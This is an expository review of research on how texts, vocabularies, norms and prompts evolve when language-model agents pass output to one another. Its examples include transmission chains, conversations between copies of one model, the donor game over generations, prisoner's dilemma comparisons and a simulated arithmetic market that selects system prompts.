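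Chains can end up in different places even when the strength is high. If a model ignored its input and produced texts of random positivity, the starting score would have no influence and the strength would be 1, even though the final texts differed widely. A straight-line fit also gives only one attractor, even when the texts form two clusters. With both Llama models, positivity split into a positive and a negative cluster, so the calculated attractor may lie between them, where there are few texts. As a check, the researchers estimated the attractors from the first ten steps and compared them with the texts after 50 steps. They judged the agreement good, but only by eye.

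The instruction also affects the result, because agents told to preserve meaning are less free to follow their own tendencies. For its chains of 15 agents, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) therefore included a condition that told agents only to relay the message, without mentioning accuracy. But even a restrictive task can damage a text if agents repeat it enough times. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that repeatedly translating documents through other languages and back distorted their information.

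### The same chains before fine-tuning

Perez and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned versions of Mixtral and the larger Llama 3 with versions that had only been pretrained. This comparison is the most direct evidence on which training stage sets an attractor.

| Property | Change in position after fine-tuning | Change in strength after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | No clear change | Stronger |
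| Positivity | No clear change | None reported |
| Difficulty | Higher | Weaker |
| Length | Lower | None reported |

Texts passed down chains of pretrained models already lost their toxicity, and fine-tuning mainly strengthened the pull towards non-toxic text. Perez and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models had this tendency because developers had removed toxic material from their training data. A simpler explanation may be enough, because most writing isn't abusive and texts that drift towards typical writing will become less abusive. For length and difficulty, however, fine-tuning changed the values towards which the texts converged.

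The comparison covers only two pairs of models, and the toxicity attractor was already so close to zero that fine-tuning could hardly have lowered it. Models without fine-tuning are also worse at following instructions. If such a model continues a request to rephrase as if it were the beginning of a document, it is doing a different task, and the task affects the strength of the attractor. The results suggest that both stages of training matter, but they don't show precisely how much each contributes.

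### What survives a retelling

Other chains show which parts of a message survive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT material that other researchers had used with people. In five preregistered experiments, the model favoured the same kinds of content as people do: information that fits gender stereotypes, negative information, social information, threats, and biologically counterintuitive ideas. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that such content is common in the training data.

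A model can favor negative information when it retells a story and still use a positive tone when it writes a new one, so this preference is compatible with the increasingly positive texts in Perez and colleagues' freer tasks. Measuring a model's bias on one task therefore doesn't show how texts will change along a chain that uses another task.

Chains can also reveal a model's prior, the probabilities it assigns to different answers before it has much evidence. Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, which became the current age in the next prompt. If GPT-4 behaves like the samplers in the theory of iterated learning, the spread of its predictions after 12 steps in each of 100 chains should match its prior. For lifespans, baking times, the length of poems and several other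 quantities, the most common answers matched those from similar experiments with people. For the reigns of pharaohs, GPT-4's answers were more realistic than people's, which tend to be too long.

The researchers used the same method to ask about future events, on which GPT-4 often refuses to speculate. The median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

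To check the method, Zhu and Griffiths had GPT-4 estimate how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. They then predicted these answers using either the prior obtained from chains or a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene on, the predictions correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86 with the chain prior and 0.85 with the uniform prior. For proteins that switch it off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the uniform prior had slightly smaller errors. These results only weakly support the method.

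The results of their coin experiment have another possible explanation. GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would come up heads, and a program used the estimate to simulate ten flips for the next step. The estimates gradually moved towards 0% or 100%, which the researchers interpret as a prior that favours extremes. But a model that repeated the share of heads it had just seen would produce a similar pattern, because random drift would move the share up and down until it reached 0% or 100%, where it would stay. If *p* is the share of heads, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across many chains, which is highest at an even split, would fall by a tenth at each step, to 28% of its initial value after 12 steps.

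### Invented languages

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) passed vocabularies down chains of Llama 3 70B agents. The words described 27 items, each a group of one, two or three identical shapes, with three possible shapes and three possible colours. At first, each word was a random string of syllables, such as "watopo". Two agents learned 15 of the words from their prompts and then used them in a game where one named an item and the other had to pick it out. Finally, each agent named all 27 items, including 12 that were new to it.

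Even without further generations, the words became more systematic. In the most structured vocabulary, "ginu" was the name of one of the shapes, "pepi" meant two and "pitite" meant three, so "ginupepi" meant two of that shape. But the agent used "ginupepi" whether the shapes were blue, orange or green. The listeners picked the right item about 70% of the time in the first round and 75% later, compared with 25% by chance.

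Six chains then continued for eight generations. The words became much easier for agents to learn, mostly after a single generation, but they also became longer and more ambiguous. The share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%, and the listeners did no better than before. In comparable experiments with people, words usually get shorter. Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' large memory for text, which makes long words no harder for them to use. They add that the agents always chose the most likely continuation, so a word that one agent used twice by mistake became more likely to appear again.

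These chains involved some selection, because only the more structured of each pair's two vocabularies went on to the next generation, but the main measure of structure still didn't rise reliably over the generations. The selection may have added to the ambiguity, since a vocabulary can score very well on structure while ignoring colour, as the "ginupepi" example shows.

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) later had people play the game with each other or with the model. Pairs of models produced less varied and more ambiguous languages than pairs of people did. Mixed pairs produced languages closer to the human ones, so the result depends on who takes part as well as on the model's tendencies.

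### Conversations between copies of one model

In a conversation, each reply also becomes part of the next agent's prompt, but the agents can read everything that came before. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which covers the model's testing and behaviour, describes long conversations between copies of Claude. The copies tended to discuss consciousness, then thank each other profusely, and finally exchange spiritual phrases and emojis and fall nearly silent. According to Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, the card calls this "spiritual bliss" state a strong and unexpected attractor that appeared "without intentional training for such behaviors". Kyle Fish, who studied the conversations at Anthropic, told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that even some conversations that started with hostility ended this way.

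Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, put the share of such conversations at over 90%. They mention the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies, so a small bias grows with every turn.

Models other than Claude also reach the spiritual state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of seven models exchange 60 messages, with no task and "Hello!" as the opening. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, which come from four different companies, reached the state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't, so the two Claude models differed from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which conversations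 had reached the state, and another judge might classify some of them differently.

The conversations changed how the models answered other questions. Without any conversation, the models described the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than people do in the same survey. After a conversation, their answers were closer to the human average on all four scales. They also responded safely to harmful requests more often, especially after conversations that had reached the spiritual state. Lopez-Sola and colleagues are cautious about the difference between conversations that reached this state and those that did not, because the two kinds came mostly from different models. With DeepSeek, even a conversation about arithmetic made harmful requests less likely to succeed.

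Conversations with a set topic also have typical endings. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns and converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. Different models started in much the same place, but copies of each model moved towards an ending characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping's score for how well the endings separate is less convincing. It compares the distance to the nearest other model's endings with the spread of the model's own, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But by definition the score is never below 1, and it would be about 2 for two models with identical endings. Repeated debates, which ended in similar regions, are better evidence, as are debates without assigned sides, where the models still moved apart.

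When two different models talked, each usually moved part of the way towards the other's typical ending. On a scale where 0 is a model's own ending and 1 is its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano moved by 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.27. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. The models' positions on the subject didn't always converge, and copies of one model didn't generally push each other towards extreme views.

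### Anchored to what?

Most of these results fail the narrow test of anchoring. A single rewriting, or a survey answer given without prior conversation, is the closest thing to an agent acting alone, and long chains and conversations often ended in different texts or answers. Toxicity is the main exception, because the models rarely write abuse unprompted and their chains also ended without it.

The evidence fits the wide sense better. As a chain gets longer, the original text usually matters less, so the result depends more on the model and the instruction. But none of these studies forecast an attractor from single rewritings, and the closest they came was forecasting from ten steps.

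Forecasting where a chain ends from single rewritings would need very precise measurements, because a bias that looks negligible in one rewriting can determine the endpoint. If one rewriting turns a score of *x* into 0.98*x* + 0.01, the attractor is at 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. A researcher who measured the slope as 0.97 would calculate 0.33 instead.

Combining models makes prediction harder still, because tests of each model with its own copies are not enough to forecast what a mixed population will do. When Perez and colleagues mixed Mistral and Llama agents in one chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between those of the two models. In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, the endings were also well off the line between the two models' typical endings, although some of this may be ordinary variation between conversations.

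All of these chains keep the weights fixed. If developers retrain each generation on the previous one's output, the models' dispositions also change. Guo and colleagues, who began each generation with the same pretrained model, found that after ten generations the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions retained only 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. The text also lost systematic links between form and meaning. Discarding the 30% of the text that did worst on tests such as answering questions about it at each step largely prevented this loss, while discarding a random 30% made no difference. Measurements of the first model may therefore be a poor guide to later generations, so researchers would have to repeat them after each round of training.

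## The donor game played over ten generations

In the chains of texts, researchers passed on nearly everything the agents wrote. The donor game adds selection, because only the agents that do well pass their strategies to the next generation. It also tests a norm that requires agents to give up resources, rather than a convention. In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes used the game to test whether groups of agents would develop a norm of giving over ten generations. Only groups running on one of the three models did, and not in every run.

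### Why give to a stranger?

People often help strangers who will never be able to return the favour. One explanation is *indirect reciprocity*: helping somebody earns a good reputation, and people prefer to help those who have one. The donor game reduces this to a single decision. In each round, one member of a pair, the donor, can give up an amount *c* so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger amount *b*. If *c* is 1, *b* is 2 and everybody gives, a member who is donor once and recipient once gains 1 overall. But a donor who keeps the 1 is better off in that round, whatever anybody else does, and a *free rider*, who accepts gifts and never gives, does best of all.

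Reputation can change this. In *image scoring*, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998, giving raises an individual's score and refusing lowers it. Donors give only to recipients whose score is high enough. A donor who refuses saves *c*, but the next donor it meets learns of this with probability *q* and refuses in turn, which costs it *b*. Refusing doesn't pay if

*qb* > *c*.

When the benefit is twice the cost, donors must therefore know the recipient's score more than half of the time.

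Under image scoring, an agent that gives to everyone does exactly as well as one that would refuse a free rider, as long as everybody has a good score. These indiscriminate givers are called *second-order free riders* because they leave punishment to others. They can become common by chance, and ordinary free riders can then benefit from their donations. Refusing a free rider also lowers the refuser's own score because, as *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out, image scoring doesn't distinguish punishment from exploitation.

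Norms with *justified punishment* solve this problem. They require donors to refuse recipients with a bad reputation, and donors with a good reputation keep it when they do. Theorists have identified eight such norms that can keep cooperation stable. To apply one, an observer needs to know both what the donor did and whether the recipient deserved it.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people who had helped or refused somebody. Nearly all the models approved of helping a recipient with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing one, but they disagreed about how to judge people who helped or refused a recipient with a bad reputation. The researchers then simulated populations of 100 in which everybody applied the same norm and the benefit to the recipient was five times the cost to the donor.

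| Norm | Helping a bad recipient is | Refusing a bad recipient is | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions were usually closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. That model's norm produced the most cooperation when everybody agreed on reputations and almost none when they could hold different opinions of the same person. The models judged stories without giving up any resources of their own, so their answers may not predict how they play.

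### Twelve agents, twelve rounds

Vallinder and Hughes didn't give their agents a reputation system. They wanted to see whether agents would invent one. A run has these steps:

1. Each of 12 agents reads the rules and writes a strategy in one sentence. The rules tell it to finish with as many units as possible and mention that the best-performing half will survive.
2. Every agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, a program pairs the agents, and each donor decides how much to give. The recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles.
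3. The six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores, and the prompt tells them to modify this advice to create their own strategy.
4. Survivors and newcomers play the game again, and so on for ten generations.

Before deciding, a donor sees a short chain of past gifts. In the paper's example, an agent in round 4 learns that its recipient gave away 60% of its units in round 3, that the agent who received those units had given 50% in round 2, and that the agent before that had given 50% in round 1. Vallinder and Hughes chose this as the minimum information needed for a norm of justified punishment. They didn't tell the agents how many rounds there would be, so the agents couldn't plan to stop giving at the end.

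The paper also states that no agent meets the same partner twice, which would rule out returning favours directly. This can't be literally true, because 12 rounds would require 12 different partners and each agent has only 11 possible ones. A repeat meeting probably matters little, because the printed prompt contains no record of an agent's own earlier meetings.

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, with five runs each. All agents in a run used the same model.

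### From 10 units to 30,720

If every donor always gives everything, the average agent finishes with 30,720 units. In round 1, half of the agents give away their 10 units and are left with nothing. The other half receive 20 and now have 30, so the average is 15. In round 2, the agents with 30 units are the donors. They give everything away, their partners receive 60, and the average is 30. From then on, the donors always hold all the units in the group, so every round doubles the total. The average after 12 rounds is

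15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720.

At that point half the agents have 61,440 units and the others have none, so survival would depend entirely on who happened to be a recipient in the last round. To avoid this, Vallinder and Hughes had each generation play the game twice, so that every agent was a recipient in the last round of one game, and ranked the agents by their average score.

Because gifts compound, scores magnify differences in generosity. The table shows what happens if every donor gives the same share in every round.

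| Share given | Average units after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

### Results for the models of 2024

Average scores rose over the generations in Claude groups but not reliably in the others. *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gives totals of 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude and a few hundred for Gemini, and reports almost no growth for GPT-4o. By the table above, Claude's scores correspond to giving about three-quarters of one's units and Gemini's to giving a little under half, so a tenfold difference in scores can come from a much smaller difference in the share given.

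GPT-4o's scores fell in all five runs, though only slightly in absolute terms. In several Gemini runs, scores rose for a while and then fell sharply. Multiplying gifts by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2 didn't change the general pattern for any model.

Vallinder and Hughes report changes in donations only for each model's best run. The average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. These are probably relative changes, because nine rises of 4.35% would take a group from 50% to 73%, which fits Claude's scores. If the rises were in percentage points, the group would reach 89%, enough for a score of about 12,000 units, roughly twice the top of the scale on the published graph.

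### What the evolved strategies do

The paper prints one randomly chosen strategy per model from the first and the tenth generation. All of them became more complex.

- **Claude** began with a gift of 40%, followed by the average of the three gifts in the chain, within limits of 10% and 70%. By the tenth generation it began with 62%. After that it gave a weighted average of the three gifts (76% of the weight on the recipient's own) plus 19%, within limits of 28% and 89%. It had a harsher rule for recipients who had given less than 24%, and small adjustments for randomness and the passing of time.
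- **GPT-4o** began with 20% and a rule to give more to generous recipients and less to stingy ones. By the tenth generation it began with 6% and never went above 42%.
- **Gemini** named no figures in either generation. It started with a "moderate" donation both times, and later added a "forgiveness factor" and more weight on the recipient's own behaviour.

The Claude strategies are precise enough to test on paper, and at least between the first- and tenth-generation examples, they went from rewarding free riding to making it a losing choice. Suppose one agent never gives, while everyone else in a large group follows the same strategy for 12 rounds. Against the first-generation strategy, the free rider ends up with about 30% more than the others. From the fourth round on, donors still give it 27% of their units, because they average its 0% with the 40% that two other agents each gave. Against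 the tenth-generation strategy, the free rider ends up with about 44% less than the others, because donors give it 25% while everyone else soon gets 89%.

The later strategy still isn't justified punishment. If an agent gives a free rider only 25%, its next donor counts both the low gift and the free rider's stinginess against it, even though the stinginess should excuse the low gift. If "plus 19%" means percentage points, the agent receives 42% instead of 89% and would have done better to be generous to the free rider. None of the numerical strategies in the paper treats a partner's stinginess as an excuse. They resemble image scoring and share its weakness, which is that anyone who punishes receives less as a result.

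When donors saw one past gift in the prompt instead of three, cooperation grew less in Claude groups and no longer grew in Gemini groups. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the longer history either allows more complex norms or shows agents how generous the population is in general. The strategies printed in the paper fit the second explanation better, because they use the earlier gifts as further evidence of how generous the population is.

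### Paying to punish

In a variant of the game, donors could also spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This kind of punishment can support cooperation in experiments with people. Here it seemed to raise the scores of Claude groups somewhat and made little difference to GPT-4o. Gemini groups did much worse because their agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, compared with 1.65% for GPT-4o and 0.06% for Claude.

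Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can make use of punishment, but its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. That is about four of the 7,200 encounters in the five runs (each with six pairs, 12 rounds, two games per generation and ten generations). Four punishments can hardly have raised the scores of whole populations. The prompt also warned agents that others might punish them, and the warning alone may have made them more generous. Claude's scores also varied so much between runs that chance could account for the improvement.

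### How much five runs can establish

Two of the five Claude runs in the main experiment failed to develop cooperation. In the first generation, agents in those runs gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that if initial generosity is below some threshold, the agents in a group will inevitably end up refusing to give to each other.

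A threshold is plausible. De Marzo and colleagues found one in groups that could settle on either of two opinions, and agents that base their gifts on the gifts they see could easily behave similarly. But five runs are weak evidence for it, because even if first-generation generosity had no effect, the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten. The runs also give only a rough estimate of how often Claude groups succeed, since three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. An obvious test would be to compare first-generation donations with outcomes in the ten other Claude runs plotted in the paper's supplement.

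The differences between models are better supported. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, they would fall in all five GPT-4o runs only 3% of the time, and the gap between Claude's scores and GPT-4o's is very large. However, these results come from one set of prompts, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that other wordings might affect the models differently.

The two findings suggest different answers to the question of anchoring. The rules and prompts were the same for all three models, so the difference between the models must come from their training. But the five Claude runs also had the same weights and prompts, and chance differences between the first 12 strategies may have decided which norm a group ended up with, much as the starting majority did in some of the opinion groups.

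The norms also moved away from what the agents wrote before reading any advice. In the printed examples, Claude's opening gifts rose from 40% to 62%, and GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%. By the narrow test, both models drifted. The wide test would require predicting these changes from measurements on single agents, which Vallinder and Hughes did not make.

### Selection or rewriting?

Claude groups could have become more generous through selection, newcomers' rewriting of the advice, or both. The Price equation separates the two effects, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure them.

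The evidence for selection is thin. In six of the ten generations of the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations in the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes take this as a sign that the Claude population had norms that rewarded cooperators. But six out of ten is about what chance would produce, and they describe the effect as quite weak.

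How newcomers rewrite the survivors' strategies may explain more. Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and GPT-4o newcomers were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes call this evidence anecdotal and say a rigorous test would compare newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) repeats the point and includes a neutral condition to address it.

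If selection produced the norm, the result is less reassuring, because the norm may not survive a change in the rules. The design makes it hard to tell whether selection did, because newcomers see the survivors' scores as well as their strategies. A newcomer might give more because the model tends towards generosity, or because it inferred from the scores that generosity succeeds.

### Newer models and other games

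All three models are now old. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the ten-generation game with models from 2025 or 2026, so the best evidence on how the ranking has changed comes from other games.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games. The games include several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

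| Model | Overall cooperation | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash was far more cooperative than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The larger recent models rank in the same order as in the donor game, with Claude highest at 69% to 71.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 56.2% and then GPT-5.4.

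That agreement may be a coincidence. GPT-4o Mini was much more cooperative than Gemini 2.0 Flash in Affonso's games, the reverse of the donor game result, even though both are closely related to the models Vallinder and Hughes used. The choice of game evidently matters as much as the developer. Affonso also tested most of the larger models only against fixed programs, with a single trial per condition, while the smaller models also played one another.

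Affonso found that when the models knew a game had ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time through round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. The donor game would miss this difference because its agents don't know when it ends, so both kinds of model could look equally generous.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), which does include selection, reports a different ranking. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into programs. Populations of 12 started with four players of each type, and successful types replaced the others until only one was left. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models, which Zúñiga Bolívar describes as a reversal of OpenAI's position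 in the donor game.

The evidence for this inversion is not very strong. With the standard prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs for GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 Mini stood out mainly when the models criticised and revised their strategies first, after which its cooperative type won 70% of runs. When aggressive players started with eight of the 12 places under the standard prompt, they took over in fewer of Claude's runs (12%) than GPT-5.4 Mini's (22%). The design also keeps the programs fixed, so it leaves out the rewriting that may have driven the donor game results.

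In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the method to four Chinese models, this time using GPT-5.4 Mini to turn every strategy into a program. Aggressive takeovers ranged from 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average was 5%, the same as for the Western models, so individual developers differed more than the Chinese and Western groups did. But cooperative strategies were the most common winners in six of 12 conditions when one model translated the strategies and in nine of 12 when another did. Some of what looks like a model's disposition may therefore come from the translation into code.

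These comparisons don't show which part of training makes a model generous. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, come closer by testing seven families of small open models before and after fine-tuning. In one of their games, a donation game, three copies of a model play 200 rounds. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, the pretrained versions gave about 54% of the time and the fully fine-tuned versions gave 9% to 12% of the time.

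The pretrained models gave about half the time, whether the gift's value to the group was 2.4 times its cost or only 1.1 times, so they may have been choosing more or less at random. The fine-tuned models responded to the stakes, if only slightly, so it would be too simple to conclude that fine-tuning makes models selfish. Seeing more of the past also reduced their cooperation, by 8 to 11 percentage points on average across six games, whereas a longer history helped in the donor game. But Liu and colleagues' players face the same partners throughout and can hold grudges, while donors use the history to judge strangers.

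The type of fine-tuning seems to matter too. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained mainly to follow instructions were often easy to exploit because they were slow to retaliate, while models trained to reason tended to go for short-term gains. Reminding several of the reasoning models to maximise their total over all rounds made them more willing to return cooperation, so their short-term play was partly due to how they interpreted the task. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they face only once, with or without reasoning, and that enforceable contracts and mediators are the most effective remedies.

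All the donor game results come from populations with a single model, although deployed agents will meet agents from other developers. Vallinder and Hughes discussed early trials with mixed groups in their interview on The Cognitive Revolution, but their 2025 conference paper includes none. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) shows how such a test could work. It tests every pair of models in a shared-risk game, using groups of six in which each model fills between one and five places. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* goes further by letting simulated users switch between models. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, it found that newer models made outcomes for society worse.

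In a mixed donor game, the effect of a stingy agent could depend heavily on when it joins. By the calculation above, it would profit from joining a group that follows Claude's first-generation strategy, and its own strategy would then be among those that newcomers read. If it joined a group using the tenth-generation strategy, it would probably finish in the bottom half, and newcomers would not see its strategy.

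## Separating selection from the model's own rewriting habits

The donor game did not show whether selection or rewriting made Claude groups more generous. One way to find out is to rerun the same population with survivors chosen at random. If behaviour still shifts in the same direction over many runs, the cause must be the rewriting. Without this control, researchers can easily credit selection with a change that the model would have made anyway.

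Models have strong rewriting habits even with computer code. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row. They kept every valid result, so there was no selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the rewrites repeated a structure from earlier in the chain. A conventional method, which replaces a random part of a program with random code, didn't converge to a comparable degree. If the researchers had also selected the best programs at each step, the convergence could have looked like adaptation.

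*An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior using a large language model* (2023), an early experiment, prescribed the direction of rewriting. Each agent's "gene" was a sentence about its personality, and at each mutation the model was instructed to make the sentence slightly more cooperative or more selfish. This guarantees changes in both directions, but the model may take bigger steps in one direction than in the other, so a run without selection is still useful to measure this imbalance.

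### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim and colleagues, October 2026) includes such a run. Its 20 agents all use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent reads before each task. The model writes the 20 starting prompts as variations on a plain prompt for an arithmetic-answering service. In each of 25 rounds, every agent gets the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

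Agents start with 1,000 units of currency and receive 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The rest depends on the condition:

- **Accuracy market:** a wrong answer costs 500 units, and tokens are free.
- **Token market:** each token the agent writes costs 1 unit, and wrong answers carry no penalty.
- **Neutral condition:** there is no money. A program removes two random agents per round.

In the two markets, an agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt. To replace it, the program picks one of the five most profitable survivors and has the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". In the neutral condition, the program instead picks a random member of the population.

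At first, agents lose units at about the same rate in both markets. An average agent in the accuracy market gets 37% of its answers right and loses 215 units per round. An average agent in the token market writes 309 tokens and loses 209. Either would go bankrupt in the fifth round. To break even, an agent must get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market, or use no more than 100 tokens in the token market.

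The table gives averages over ten runs per condition.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding prompts with surviving descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Every run of the accuracy market ended with accuracy at least as high as every run of the token market. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Late prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work "step by step" and double-check calculations, while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

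### Losing a quality that nobody penalised

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though wrong answers carried no penalty there, because accuracy and token use are *correlated traits*, which change together because they share a cause. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through a long multiplication only by writing out the steps in its answer, and a prompt that discouraged writing also discouraged those steps.

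Suppose four agents use 100, 200, 400 and 500 tokens and get 10%, 20%, 60% and 70% of their answers right, an average of 40%. The two that use the most tokens go bankrupt and are eliminated. The average then falls to 15%, even though elimination did not depend on accuracy.

Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so selection didn't create it.

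Nobody told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. They had no memory and received no feedback, and the model that rewrote the prompts wasn't given the payment rule either. Newcomers in the donor game could work out what paid, but these agents had no information to plan with. Agents that answered without any working were following their instructions, and they became common because the others went bankrupt.

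The agents also never communicated, so each answer is what Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives when it works alone with a particular prompt. The populations moved far from the model's behaviour with the original prompt, but only by collecting prompts that already made the model behave that way. A researcher who had measured how tokens relate to accuracy in single agents could have predicted the direction of both changes, but only if they also knew the payment rule, because the same model ended up at 94% in one market and 10% in the other.

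### How much of the change was rewriting?

The neutral populations also became more accurate, by 29 points, but Pilgrim and colleagues report this change as not significant. They ran 12 tests and adjusted the results, because running more tests makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The adjustment raised the probability of a shift this consistent arising by chance from 3.9% to 11.7%. With only ten runs, a non-significant result is weak evidence against a rewriting bias. The test statistic implies that accuracy rose in at least seven of the ten runs, and token use rose as well. The model probably tends to make a plain prompt more elaborate, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule this out.

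If the shift is real, it happened quickly, with each rewriting adding about 12 points of accuracy. Replacing a tenth of the population per round adds an average of 0.1 rewritings to each agent's prompt, so by the last round the average prompt had been through only 2.4 more rewritings than in the first.

This helps to estimate the effect of selection in the accuracy market. Subtracting the neutral result (67%) from the market result (94%) gives an estimate of 27 points, which is probably too low. The accuracy market had only about 19 replacements per run, compared with 48 in the neutral condition, because few agents went bankrupt once most answers were right. With less than one extra rewriting per prompt, at 12 points each, rewriting would explain about 11 points of the 57-point rise and selection the rest. The estimate is rough, since profitable parents aren't typical and later rewritings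 may add less than early ones.

The token market had about as many replacements as the neutral condition, so the comparison is fairer. Rewriting alone raised accuracy to 67%, while rewriting and selection together lowered it to 10%. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that selection can move a population against the model's rewriting habits. However, the neutral runs mostly show how the model rewrites ordinary prompts. Once a prompt requires silence, the model may rewrite it into something even terser, so rewriting could explain part of the drop.

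Other studies keep selection but remove rewriting. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, an agent that changes its type draws a strategy from a stock that the models wrote in advance. After 2,000 generations, the simulated populations fluctuate around an attractor that depends on the payoffs and the available strategies rather than on repeated rewriting. *CoopEval* simulates populations in which models that earn more than average become more common. In one case, Qwen-30B ranked second-best when all models were equally common, but second-worst after selection had changed the mix. A strategy's success can therefore depend on which competitors are left, so a single tournament may not predict what selection will favour.

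### Prisoner's dilemmas in three languages

Selection and rewriting are harder to separate when the agents interact. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, follows populations of 50 GPT-4o agents over 100 generations. The agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Their strategies are English, French or Hindi prompts that spread by copying and change by mutation.

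Cooperation survived in every language and every kind of network. It was highest in networks with a few well-connected hubs, and it swung widely when all agents were connected to each other or to a single centre. English populations kept a balanced mix of strategies, French ones were the most volatile, and Hindi ones drifted towards defection.

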